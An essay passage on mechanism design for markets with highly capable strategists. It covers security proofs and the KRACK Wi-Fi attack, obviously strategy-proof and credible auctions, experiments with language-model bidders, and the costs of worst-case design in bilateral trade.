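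A system can also be insecure even when the proofs about its parts are sound. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how this happened with Wi-Fi. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the opening exchange between a device and a router produces a strong secret key. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same key and counter value twice. But apparently nobody had looked closely at the two parts together. An attacker who blocks one acknowledgement makes the router resend a message, and the device then reinstalls the old key and resets its counter to zero.

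Koblitz and Menezes conclude that provable security, in the strict sense of mathematical proof, does not exist. They prefer to call such a proof an "argument", because outsiders are more likely to question an argument. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich had dismissed one of their earlier articles as "utterly wrong" and accused them of misunderstanding theoretical research in cryptography.

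The practical disagreement is narrower than this suggests. Koblitz and Menezes grant that a proof rules out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest and on the proof's assumptions. They also grant that difficulty in completing a proof can expose a weak point in the design. The Wi-Fi case supports the defenders. The encryption proofs explicitly required that no counter value repeat under the same key, so a tester who looked for ways to make the counter repeat would have been looking in the right place. The second-price auction also has conditions that a designer can test: bids must arrive, bidders must act separately, and the seller must follow the rules.

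### Proving AI systems safe

Some AI researchers want to extend proof much further. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Supporters can point to Wi-Fi, since *Falling through the KRACKs* ends by calling for machines to verify protocols, preferably together with the code that runs them. A machine can check combinations of parts that no human reviewer has the patience to work through.

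Andrew Dickson replied to proposals of this type in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model behind it, and that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model well enough.

The specification can fail too. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) describes a researcher who wanted to prove that an operating system leaked no information. The formula he chose to express this was true of every function, so a proof of it would have shown nothing about his system, even though a machine checker would have accepted it.

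For a market, both sides are partly right. Verified auction software could rule out the malformed message Ana used to drop Ben's bid, but it would not stop Ana from paying Ben to bid zero, because both bids would be valid.

### Whether proof redirects a strong attacker

Some critics go further and argue that a proof steers a capable attacker towards the channels it leaves out. Koblitz and Menezes credit a version of this argument to Brian Snow, who observed that security proofs help adversaries by showing them which attacks are not worth trying.

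Suppose a strategist has 100 hours to spend on a market and a 1% chance of finding a flaw in the software for each hour it spends looking. If it spends half its time looking and half on cleverer bidding, it has about a 40% chance of finding a flaw. If it learns from a proof that cleverer bidding is useless, it spends all 100 hours on the software, and the chance rises to 63%. The proof saves the strategist 50 hours of wasted effort but may leave everyone else worse off, since a software attack can do far more damage than a shrewd bid.

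If this is right, we would expect participants in markets with similar stakes to put more effort into gaining speed, exploiting software flaws and making side deals where the bidding rule is strategy-proof than where it isn't. The gap should also widen as participants become more capable, because weaker ones may not understand or trust the proof.

The record from cryptography does not settle whether proofs redirect attackers to unmodelled channels. Successful attacks on proven systems do go through such channels, but if the proofs are correct they have to, whether or not any attacker has read them. Attackers were also exploiting physical leaks by the 1940s, long before cryptographers wrote proofs of this kind. And the effect depends on search taking a lot of time or effort. A strategist that can examine the bids and the software thoroughly in an afternoon gains little from knowing it can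 skip the bids. The redirection claim is plausible for attackers with limited resources, but the larger-game argument doesn't need it, because an omitted channel is just as open to an attacker who finds it by accident.

### Modelling each channel in turn

Defenders of worst-case design also reply that once somebody finds a channel outside the model, the designer can add it and prove the result again. For the late bid, she might keep the auction open until every registered bidder's bid has arrived. If Ana pays 1 to delay Ben, she still pays 8 for the painting and ends up with 1 instead of 2, so she no longer benefits from delaying him.

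Cryptographers work this way. After the attacks on Wi-Fi, *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* modelled several of them in Tamarin, a program that checks protocols, to find out whether the software had violated a required property or the list of required properties was inadequate. TLS went through the same cycle more than once, and its 2018 version dropped the troublesome mode of encryption.

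This reply leaves out how long each round takes. Human researchers took twelve years after the Wi-Fi proof to find and publish an attack, and nine years after the Bluetooth proof. A superhuman strategist might find the next flaw in days and would have no reason to publish it, so the designer might never learn that her model was missing something. Her best hope is to run an equally capable search herself before the market opens, as Mozilla did with its browser.

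Some channels are also very hard to model. Cryptographers have tried to cover every physical leak at once by proving that a protocol stays secure as long as no more than, say, half of the secret key is exposed. Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could be sure of that limit, when the leakage depends on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get. They consider this approach hopeless and recommend specific countermeasures instead. The protocols it produces are also more complicated than the ones they replace, which gives an attacker more places to try. The painting auction has a small version of this problem. Once it waits for every registered bidder, anyone can stall the sale by registering and never bidding.

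## The case for simple and transparent formats

If every added safeguard gives an attacker something else to exploit, a simpler mechanism might be safer. Supporters of simple formats argue that a mechanism with fewer actions, intermediate states and discretionary steps by the operator has less to exploit, and that people can check more of what remains. The argument is familiar in finance, where *Simple rules for a complex regulatory world* blames complicated regulation for regulators' errors and for regulatory arbitrage, in which firms rearrange their business to fall under the rules that suit them best.

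### Easy to play or easy to audit

"Simple" can mean that a participant easily sees what to do, or that the whole mechanism is small enough for somebody to check. Chess is simple only in the second sense. Its rules fill a few pages, but as the economist Shengwu Li notes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), real players often miss forced wins that computers have found. In the US government's 2017 auction to buy back broadcast rights, television stations just had to accept or refuse a falling offer, which made it simple in the first sense. But most stations couldn't have checked the algorithms behind it, and some owners could still game it.

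Smaller auction formats are much easier to audit. With three bidders, one painting and whole-number bids from 0 to 10, there are 11³ = 1,331 combinations of bids, and a computer can test them all. If the seller instead offers ten paintings and takes bids on any package of them, each bidder can name prices for 1,023 packages, and no computer could try every combination. Exhaustive testing covers only actions in the model, but a short program also has fewer places where an action outside the model, like the malformed message that dropped Ben's bid, could cause a failure.

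Participants have good reason to want a way to check whether a mechanism is strategy-proof. The National Resident Matching Program, which matches American medical graduates with hospitals, once claimed that applicants did best to rank hospitals truthfully, although its algorithm did not guarantee this. Google made a similar claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes both were honest mistakes. Some researchers have proposed letting participants run a program that verifies strategy-proofness. *Approximation Guarantee of OSP Mechanisms* argues that such programs can take exponentially long, and that participants then have to trust the verifier instead of the mechanism.

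### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li's earlier paper, *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), gives the best-known definition of a mechanism that is easy to play. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at each choice, the worst result of truthful play is at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

Ordinary strategy-proofness compares an honest strategy *h* with a departure *d* while the rivals do the same thing on both sides. Obvious strategy-proofness drops that requirement:

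min over *r* of *U*(*h*, *r*) ≥ max over *r* of *U*(*d*, *r*),

where *r* covers everything rivals might do, consistent with what the participant has seen by the time *h* and *d* first part.

Suppose Ben values the painting at 8 and is considering a bid of 9 in the sealed second-price auction. A bid of 9 might win at a price of 3 and gain him 5, while a bid of 8 might lose and gain him nothing. Since 0 is less than 5, the auction fails the test. Bidding 8 is still dominant, but to see this Ben has to notice that whenever 9 would win at 3, so would 8.

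In an ascending clock auction, the price rises from zero and each bidder either stays in or quits for good. The last one left pays the price at which the previous one quit. Suppose Ben values the painting at 8 and the price has reached 6. If he quits, he gets 0. If he stays and plans to quit at 8, he either wins for no more than 8 or gets 0, so he can't do worse than by quitting. Once the price passes 8, quitting gives him 0 and staying can only win him the painting at a loss. At each price, he can decide without comparing staying and quitting separately for each way the others might bid.

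Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person can recognise as dominant without reasoning case by case. He also proved that a rule has an obviously strategy-proof version if and only if an operator can carry it out using only promises that each participant could catch her breaking. A television station doesn't need to audit the auctioneer's software to know that it should refuse any offer below what its licence is worth to it.

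People do play such mechanisms better. In a 1987 experiment by Kagel and two colleagues, the price matched the theoretical prediction in 76% of clock auctions but at most 20% of sealed second-price auctions. Li ran a larger comparison with 144 students in groups of four. Over the first five rounds, the price missed the prediction by $8.04 on average with sealed bids and $3.19 with a clock. Over the next five, the errors fell to $4.99 and $1.77. When the students divided up prizes instead, 36% of games missed the predicted outcome if they submitted ranked lists, compared with 7% if they took turns picking.

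Obviousness may not explain all of this. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) examines a "passive clock", in which people submit sealed bids and then watch a rising clock determine the outcome. Bidders make their only choice before the clock starts, so the mechanism is no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed-bid auction. Yet the passive clock removed about half the difference in errors between sealed bids and a real clock on which bidders could see rivals leave, so some of the benefit seems to come from the display.

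The definition also includes some games that are hard to play. A player with a forced win at chess has an obviously dominant strategy, because its worst result is a win and no deviation can do better. Pycia and Troyan (2023) therefore limited how far ahead a participant must plan. In the clock auction, Ben needs to look only one step ahead. At a price of 1, he can stay in, planning to quit at 2, and then reconsider when the price reaches 2.

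Börgers and Li (2019) extended the idea of simplicity to mechanisms that have no dominant strategy. They asked whether a participant can choose well knowing only how likely others are to have each set of preferences, without guessing what they believe. A seller who names a take-it-or-leave-it price can do this, because the buyer will accept any price below his value. If both sides name prices and split the difference, each has to guess what the other expects. Simplicity of this kind protects less against a superhuman strategist than strategy-proofness does, since a seller who estimates the buyer's value better still earns more.

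### A seller who breaks her own rules

So far the seller has followed her own rules. Suppose instead that she lies about the bids. In the sealed second-price auction, Ana bids 10 and Ben bids 8, the next-highest bid. The seller opens the envelopes and tells Ana that the next bid was 9.99. Ana pays 1.99 too much and can't object, because an honest auction might have looked the same to her. If she expects this, she should bid less than 10, and to decide how much less, she again has to forecast her rivals' bids.

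Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, define a credible mechanism as one whose operator can't gain by breaking the rules in ways no single participant could detect. They study auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and charge only the winner, for bidders whose private values come independently from the same distribution. No such auction is sealed-bid, strategy-proof and credible at once. Each standard format, with the best minimum price, has two of the three properties:

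| Format | Sealed-bid | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending clock | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the seller can't raise the price by inventing a rival bid, because the winner pays her own bid. In an ascending clock auction, the seller could pretend that another bidder is still in. Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and Ben quits at 8. The seller can sell to Ana for 8 or let the price run on to 9. Ana has only an even chance of staying until 9, so running on earns 4.5 on average. But cheating can be profitable at low prices. If Ben quits at 3, running on to 5 succeeds five times in seven and earns about 3.6 on average. The seller can remove this temptation by announcing a minimum price of 5 at the start, which is also the minimum that maximises her revenue.

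Auction operators do cheat. Akbarpour and Li cite a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot, and the trade press reports that online advertising sellers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Major advertising exchanges have since moved from second-price to first-price auctions, partly because buyers wanted transparency. Giving up the second-price format is a real loss if some bidders are superhuman strategists, because it gives bidders no advantage from forecasting their rivals' bids.

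Even the first-price auction is credible only under certain assumptions. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the revenue-maximising version stops being credible when the seller privately knows her cost. An ascending auction can still maximise revenue credibly in that case.

Bidders might also detect cheating by comparing bids. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, study how hard it is to detect departures from a promised mechanism. Ana and Ben together can't prove that the bid of 9.99 was fake, because Cleo might have made it, so all three have to compare bids. On this measure, deferred acceptance is as hard to audit as a mechanism can be. Its index equals the number of applicants, so some departures may escape notice unless participants see every ranking and score. The language models in Hoshino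 and colleagues' experiment were mostly honest under deferred acceptance, but applicants can't easily tell whether the operator is following the rules.

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) proposes a way around the trilemma using a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can see through it, and the sender can't change its contents.

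1. Each bidder sends the seller a commitment to a bid, and the seller forwards all the commitments to everyone.
2. The bidders open their commitments, and the seller forwards the opened bids.
3. Anyone who leaves a commitment unopened pays a fine to the winner.

The seller can no longer invent a bid of 9.99 after reading Ana's 10, because she would have had to commit to it beforehand. The fine is needed because she could still commit to dozens of fake bids and open only the useful ones. A fake bid of 11 would beat Ana's if the seller opened it, and the seller pays the fine if she doesn't. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a large enough fine deters this cheating when very high values are sufficiently rare. For some distributions where very high values are more common, no fine is large enough, even with a single buyer. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item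 Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) presents a later design that covers every distribution by adding more rounds and deposits that change as the auction proceeds. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports another design that works over any public broadcast channel.

All this keeps bidding easy, but an auditor then has to check cryptographic software, deposits and a communication channel. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) points out that some designs that build on such auctions treat the cryptography as a black box and don't discuss how to implement it. This omission is serious, because Bluetooth pairing failed when devices ran a slightly different protocol from the one in the proof.

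### Simple formats with AI bidders

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether auction formats that help people also help language models. Three copies of a model bid for an item, and each copy's value for it was drawn at random from $0 to $49. The copies either submitted sealed bids in a second-price auction or decided at each 50-cent step of a clock whether to stay in, without being told when rivals left. The researchers chose older models because they could follow the task but still made mistakes.

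| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models bid too low, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too high. The models' most common plan was to bid a little under value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only in a first-price auction. The clock format helped every model, though it helped Gemini only slightly.

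Explaining the sealed auction better also helped. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a win or a loss cut it to $1.29. But asking them to consider what their rivals would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

The matching results are harder to interpret. Four students applied to four schools under deferred acceptance, either by submitting a full ranking or by answering questions such as whether a given school was their favourite among those left. In the full rankings, Claude put 6% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, Gemini 8%, GPT-4o 1% and Gemma 3%. In the question format, Claude got 16 of 194 decisions wrong and Gemma 3 of 210, while Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the questions reduced mistakes, because a wrong answer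 and a misordered pair are different kinds of error. Telling models that a rejection only sends them on to their next choice did reduce mistakes, cutting the average ranking error from 4.2% to 0.2%.

More capable models had almost no room to improve. In the ordinary sealed auction, bids from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of 3 cents, and the models often explained before bidding why bidding their value was the dominant strategy. But when the researchers described the same auction as having a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of these cases, it had correctly worked out the best bid for the wrong format, a first-price auction. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

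Obvious strategy-proofness therefore adds little beyond ordinary strategy-proofness for a strong AI bidder, provided the bidder has read the rules correctly. Hoshino and colleagues' results support this. Their models almost always reported their preferences truthfully under random serial dictatorship with submitted lists, even though that format is not obviously strategy-proof. But Gemini did worse under top trading cycles, which Li proved has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more participants, so the concept may still help predict where weaker models make mistakes.

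The larger benefit goes to whoever bids against the strong player. Suppose Ben values the painting at 8 and Ana values it at 6. Ben's software, like Gemma, bids 5 below his value, so it offers 3. Ana bids honestly and wins the painting for 3, though Ben could have bought it for 6 and gained 2. A clock auction would probably have prevented his mistake.

### Whether fewer rules leave less to exploit

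A format that is easier to play can involve more actions and give attackers more opportunities. A sealed bidder submits one number, while a bidder in Zhu and colleagues' clock auction may have to answer nearly a hundred questions. If the software treats silence as quitting, a rival who can delay messages has nearly a hundred chances to knock that bidder out. A market that takes orders in conversation with a language model may feel simplest of all, but it has no fixed list of actions to check.

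A clock auction can also help a cartel. Li proves that in any obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can depart from honesty together and leave every member strictly better off. If Ben quits at zero as a favour to Ana, she saves money but he gains nothing. Li explicitly assumes no payments outside the mechanism, and the result fails if Ana pays Ben for the favour. If the two also meet in a series of auctions, an open clock lets Ana see immediately when Ben stays in past the agreed price, and she can punish him by bidding up the next lot he wants. Akbarpour and Li mention that auctioneers may keep the winner's name secret because secrecy tempts cartel members to cheat on each other.

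Hiding when bidders leave, as Zhu and colleagues did, removes much of this information. But in an earlier experiment they cite, people bid better when they could see others drop out. The designer may therefore have to choose between helping weak bidders and withholding information from a cartel. If all the bidders are strong, she loses little by hiding the exits.

Simple auction formats can also allocate goods inefficiently when the goods are worth more together. Suppose a seller auctions the two panels of a painting in separate clock auctions, one after the other. Ana values the pair at 10 and a single panel at nothing. Ben wants only the first panel, which he values at 4. Cleo wants only the second, which she values at 3 or 9.5 with equal probability. If Ana buys the first panel for 4, she will then pay up to 10 for the second. She gains 3 if Cleo's value is low and loses 3.5 if it is high,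 for an average loss of 0.25, so she stays out. When Cleo's value is low, which happens half the time, she and Ben get panels worth 7 in total to them, although Ana values the pair at 10, so efficiency is only 70%.

A single bid for the pair would solve Ana's problem, but allowing bids on packages creates new ways to manipulate the auction. *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) finds classes of auctions in which bidders do better by also bidding on packages they don't want. This supports the attack-surface view, at least for package auctions that are not strategy-proof.

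A better clock auction can't recover everything either. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) recounts a proof that with several goods, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism always gives them to the people who value them most, even when each good's value to a bidder doesn't depend on the others. Selling two paintings on separate clocks shows why the test is so hard to pass. If Ben quits the first auction early, he might win the second painting for nothing, but if he stays in honestly, he might win neither.

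Removing discretion takes away a dishonest operator's chances to cheat, but it also takes away the kind of judgement that lets courts neutralise most legal loopholes.

Existing measures of manipulability don't show how much simplicity reduces exploitation. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) reviews several measures of how easily participants can manipulate a mechanism, including how long it takes to compute a profitable lie, how often one exists and how many participants have one. None of them measures the number of rules or actions. The difficulty of computing a profitable lie is unlikely to be a good defence against a superhuman strategist, since some voting rules that are hard to manipulate in theory are easy to manipulate in practice.

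In the nearest experiment, *Effects of Price Complexity on Market Outcomes* (2024), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let sellers in a laboratory market state a price as one number or split it into as many as eight or sixteen parts. With more parts, sellers asked for higher totals and buyers chose the more expensive offer more often. But this measures how complexity confuses human buyers, and a program that can add sixteen numbers would not be confused this way. No study appears to vary the number of rules or actions in a mechanism and measure how much a capable agent can extract from each version. The number of rules might also be the wrong measure, because an extra rule can remove an exploit, as the fine for unopened commitments does.

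## The case that worst-case design gives up too much

Protecting a market against every belief participants might hold can reduce the gains from trade, even if nobody ever attacks it. A designer usually knows something about the participants, such as roughly what second-hand bicycles are worth to them, and rules that use this knowledge can produce more gains than rules that ignore it. Critics of worst-case design argue that it discards this knowledge to guard against beliefs that participants may never hold.

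### What a posted price loses

Suppose Ana owns a bicycle that Ben might buy. Her cost, the least she would accept, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and so is Ben's value, the most he would pay. Both know these odds, but each knows only their own figure. If they traded whenever Ben's value was above Ana's cost, the bicycle would change hands half the time, and the gap between value and cost when they traded would average about $33. The expected gains from trade would therefore be about $17.

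Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen in equilibrium if taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the trade. Their theorem assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, that their ranges overlap and that every figure within each range is possible. Ben gains by pretending to value the bicycle less, and Ana by pretending that it costs her more, so the rules have to reward them for honesty. In this example, making every worthwhile trade happen would take an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which is as much as the trades are worth. Without a subsidy, the gap between Ben's value and Ana's cost has to average at least 1/2 across the trades that take place, so some trades with small gaps must be lost.

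With these odds, a simple double auction can achieve the Bayesian optimum, the best result available when each trader's plan only has to be the best reply to the other's under correct beliefs. Ana and Ben each name a price, and if Ben's is at least as high as Ana's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, Ben bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 when his value is *v*, and Ana asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 when her cost is *c*. They trade when his value exceeds her cost by at least 1/4, which gives the optimal expected gains of 9/64.

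A designer who wants dominant strategies has much less choice. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that give both traders a dominant strategy. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Ben would shade his report if it affected the price he pays, and Ana would shade hers if it affected the price she receives. Since Ana receives exactly what Ben pays, the price can't depend on either report. The best posted price here is 1/2.

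| Rule | Chance of trade | Average gap in a trade | Expected gains | Share of full gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (unattainable) | 50% | 1/3 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Double auction in equilibrium | 28% | 1/2 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

The posted price therefore gets 89% of the Bayesian optimum. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, calls this "a seemingly modest cost". The two rules lose different trades. If Ben's value is 0.4 and Ana's cost is 0.1, only the double auction sells the bicycle. If Ben's value is 0.55 and Ana's cost is 0.45, only the posted price does.

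### How bad the loss can get

Other odds can make the loss much larger. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Bayesian optimum achieves at least half of the full gains whatever the odds, as long as the buyer's and seller's values are independent. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of the gains that the best posted price secures in the worst case. That share is 54% if the possible gains are on average as large as the item's value to the seller, 36% if they are a tenth as large, and 26% if they are a hundredth as large. It keeps falling towards zero as the gains shrink relative to that value.

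In the worst cases, almost every buyer is ordinary but a very rare one would pay a fortune, while sellers' costs vary widely. Domain names may be a market of this kind. A low price shuts out high-cost sellers, and a high price loses the ordinary buyers.

The loss looks smaller if the measure includes the item's value to a seller who keeps it. On that measure, the best posted price guarantees 73.8% of the maximum. Lin and colleagues cite a design by Dobzinski and Shaulker that guarantees 74.6% but gives only the seller a dominant strategy. Giving up the buyer's dominant strategy therefore raises the known guarantee by less than one percentage point.

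Another reason posted prices are the only option is that the seller must receive everything the buyer pays. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, let the mechanism charge the buyer more than it pays the seller and destroy the difference. This doesn't help if the reports alone decide whether a trade takes place. If the rules sell the bicycle when Ana's cost is 0.1 and Ben's value is 0.2, and also when her cost is 0.5 and his value is 0.6, they must also sell it when her cost is 0.1 and his value is 0.6. But in that last case Ben can pay at most 0.2 by reporting a value of 0.2, and Ana can get at least 0.5 by reporting a cost of 0.5, so somebody else would have to supply at least 0.3.

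A rule that sells only with some probability in the first two cases can avoid the deficit. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, for some odds, such rules leave both traders better off by an arbitrarily large factor than any posted price does, even after subtracting the money destroyed. But these rules can't guarantee any fixed share of the full gains either.

### Where robustness is free and where it is impossible

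In the painting auction, robust design gives up nothing. The second-price auction is efficient, and when bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, it typically also earns the seller the most if the minimum price is set correctly. The same is true of robust design in some simple trades. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a posted price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade.

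Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) proved more generally that for any Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism, there is a strategy-proof one that gives every participant the same expected payoff, whatever their preferences, and produces the same expected total surplus. The theorem requires that preferences be private, independent, linear and describable by a single number. It generally fails when these conditions do not hold.

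The bicycle example meets all of the theorem's conditions, yet the posted price still falls short of the double auction because the theorem doesn't require payments to balance in every trade. Suppose a broker between Ana and Ben lets them trade when his reported value exceeds her reported cost by at least 1/4. Ben pays Ana's reported cost plus 1/4, and Ana receives Ben's reported value minus 1/4. Neither can change their own price by lying, so honesty is dominant for both, and the expected gains are the full 9/64. If Ben's value is 0.9 and Ana's cost is 0.1, he pays 0.35, she receives 0.65 and the broker covers the difference of 0.30. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the broker keeps 0.20. With the assumed odds, the broker breaks even on average.

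So the loss of 1/64 in the bicycle example comes from requiring both dominant strategies and exact balance in each trade. A broker who accepts the risk of imbalance can remove that loss, but can then lose money to collusion. If Ben and Ana agree that he will report 1 and she will report 0, he pays 0.25, she receives 0.75, and they share 0.50 of the broker's money, whether or not Ben wants the bicycle. Under a posted price, they would gain nothing from such an agreement.

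Large markets reduce the loss in another way. In 1992 the economist Preston McAfee described a strategy-proof double auction for many buyers and sellers. Suppose four buyers value a bicycle at $90, $80, $60 and $20, and four sellers have costs of $10, $30, $50 and $70. The first three pairs should trade, for total gains of $140. McAfee's rule first tests a price of $45, halfway between the fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost. The third seller would refuse that price because her cost is $50, so the third pair doesn't trade, and $10 of the gains, or 7%, is lost. The other two buyers pay $60 each, their sellers receive $50 each, and the organiser keeps the difference. Since the rule never loses more than the least valuable of the worthwhile trades, the share lost tends to shrink as the market grows.

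At the other extreme, requiring robustness can rule out every useful mechanism. Suppose Ana and Ben each hold part of the evidence about whether an oil field is worth drilling, so each one's information affects what the field is worth to the other. Strategy-proofness makes little sense here because Ben's best report depends on whether Ana's is true, so theorists use ex post incentive compatibility instead. Carroll recounts a 2006 theorem by Jehiel and three colleagues showing that, in a broad class of such settings, the only mechanisms that meet this condition are those that pick the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

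A designer can still look for the highest guaranteed revenue. Carroll describes work on selling an object that is worth the same to every bidder, when the seller doesn't know how much each bidder has learned about its value. Among standard formats, the first-price auction guarantees the seller the most revenue. That guarantee covers the worst case for bidders' information, but bidders in a first-price auction gain from forecasting their rivals' bids. A designer worried about superhuman strategists therefore has to check which worst case a guarantee covers.

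Requiring dominant strategies can also reduce transparency. *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Nagel and Saitto, 2025) shows that it often requires severely limiting what participants can see of each other's earlier moves, although experiments suggest that seeing those moves can make behaviour more predictable.

### Whether the worst case is the right test

Even where robustness sacrifices little, it isn't clear that a designer who cares about the worst case should insist on dominant strategies. Carroll gives an example from voting with unrestricted preferences, where essentially the only strategy-proof rules that allow randomness pick a voter by lot and let that voter choose the outcome. Börgers and Smith proposed letting voters look for a compromise first, with each voter able to veto it and force the lottery. Since nobody has to accept less than the lottery offers, each voter expects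 to do at least as well as under the lottery alone, and some expect to do better. A weak strategist keeps a guaranteed minimum, although a strong one may get most of the benefit from compromise.

The best-known defence of dominant strategies comes from Chung and Ely (2007), whose argument Carroll summarises. They consider a seller who knows how likely each combination of buyers' values is, but not what the buyers believe about each other. She judges each auction by its expected revenue under the buyer beliefs that are worst for it, and picks the auction that scores highest (the maxmin criterion). Chung and Ely proved that, under a regularity condition on those probabilities, no auction beats the best strategy-proof one by this criterion. In their worst case, a buyer with a value of 6 holds the beliefs about his rivals that would be correct if he knew only that his value was at least 6. Without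 the condition, the result can fail. In one of their examples, whatever the seller assumes about the buyers' beliefs, some auction with side bets earns her more than any strategy-proof one.

Tilman Börgers objected in 2017 that a guarantee this cautious can still be wasteful. *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) reports his result that, in Chung and Ely's setting, for every strategy-proof mechanism there is another that never does worse and sometimes does better. The other mechanism uses bets between participants who disagree.

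In a simplified version, the seller offers Ana and Ben a bet before a second-price auction on whether Cleo will bid above 5. Ana thinks the chance is 70%, and Ben thinks it is 40%. Ana pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays her 1 if Cleo bids above 5. Ben receives 0.50 and pays 1 if Cleo does. Ana and Ben each expect to gain 0.10, and the seller keeps 0.10 for certain. If they had agreed about Cleo, neither would have bet, and the seller would have earned only the auction revenue.

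The seller gains from this and gives up nothing. But if Ana is a superhuman forecaster and Ben isn't, the bet transfers money from him to her, so predicting rivals becomes profitable again. If Ben knows that Ana is a superhuman forecaster, he should refuse the bet, and then the seller gains nothing from offering it. Börgers's objection is therefore strongest when participants disagree and neither has reason to think the other is better informed.

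Börgers and colleagues give another example of waste, this one without bets. A seller faces two bidders, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, but she doesn't know how the two values are related. Among standard strategy-proof auctions, a second-price auction with a random minimum price has the best guaranteed revenue. When both values are 0.3, it sells the object 40% of the time and earns 0.12 on average. A modified auction sells it 80% of the time in that case and earns 0.24 on average. It does at least as well in every other case and is still strategy-proof. The maxmin criterion ranks the two auctions equally because they have the same worst case. Börgers and colleagues also prove that no mechanism beats a second-price auction with a fixed minimum price in this way.

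Carroll takes the maxmin criterion less literally. He argues that a designer who uses it need not care only about the worst case, because it can be a way to express that a mechanism works with very little information. He concludes that designers can sometimes do better without strategy-proofness, and that how much better is often unknown. Dmitry Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a Russian school of control theory that has long judged rules by their guaranteed result when the unknowns have no agreed probabilities.

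Yamashita (2015), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies*, offers a different defence, which takes the worst case over what participants do instead of what they believe and assumes only that they avoid dominated strategies. Under certain conditions on the designer's own probability estimates, second-price auctions and posted prices then give the best guarantee. This defence fits superhuman strategists better than Chung and Ely's argument because it doesn't require the designer to predict how participants turn their beliefs into actions.

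### When the assumed odds are wrong

Defenders of worst-case design also reply that the Bayesian optimum is optimal only if its assumptions hold. Suppose a designer runs the best mechanism for the bicycle by asking Ana and Ben to report their figures and selling when the reported gap is at least 1/4, at the price the double auction would have produced. Honesty is an equilibrium if costs and values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. But if costs fall between 0.4 and 0.5 and values between 0.5 and 0.6, every trade is worthwhile, yet honest traders never trade because the gap is never more than 0.2. A posted price of 1/2 would sell the bicycle every time.

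The traders can still make the sale by lying. If Ben's value is 0.55 and Ana's cost is 0.45, he can claim 0.625 and she can claim 0.375, and they trade at 1/2. Each trader's best lie depends on the other's, so whoever better predicts the other's lie can expect a better price.

A posted price is also vulnerable to some mistakes. If costs fell between 0.7 and 0.8 and values between 0.8 and 0.9, nothing would sell at a price of 1/2. Even with the original odds, a price of 0.8 would produce gains of only 0.08. The designer doesn't have to know how Ana and Ben reason, but she still has to know roughly what bicycles are worth.

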